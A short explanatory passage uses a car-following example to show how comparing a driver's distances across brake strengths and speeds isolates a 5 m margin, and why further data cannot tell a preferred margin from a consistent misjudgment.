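Suppose one driver stays 45 m behind the truck in the car with weak brakes and 30 m behind it in the car with strong ones, both at 20 m/s. Subtracting the stopping distances leaves 5 m in each case, so two environments are enough to separate the effect of the brakes from the driver's own margin. The 5 m could be an allowance for a reaction time of a quarter of a second. Recordings at 10 m/s would test that, because such an allowance would shrink to 2.5 m. If the margin stays at 5 m, the driver may want that margin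 or may misjudge every distance by 5 m. More cars and speeds would give the same 5 m under either explanation, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the driver.
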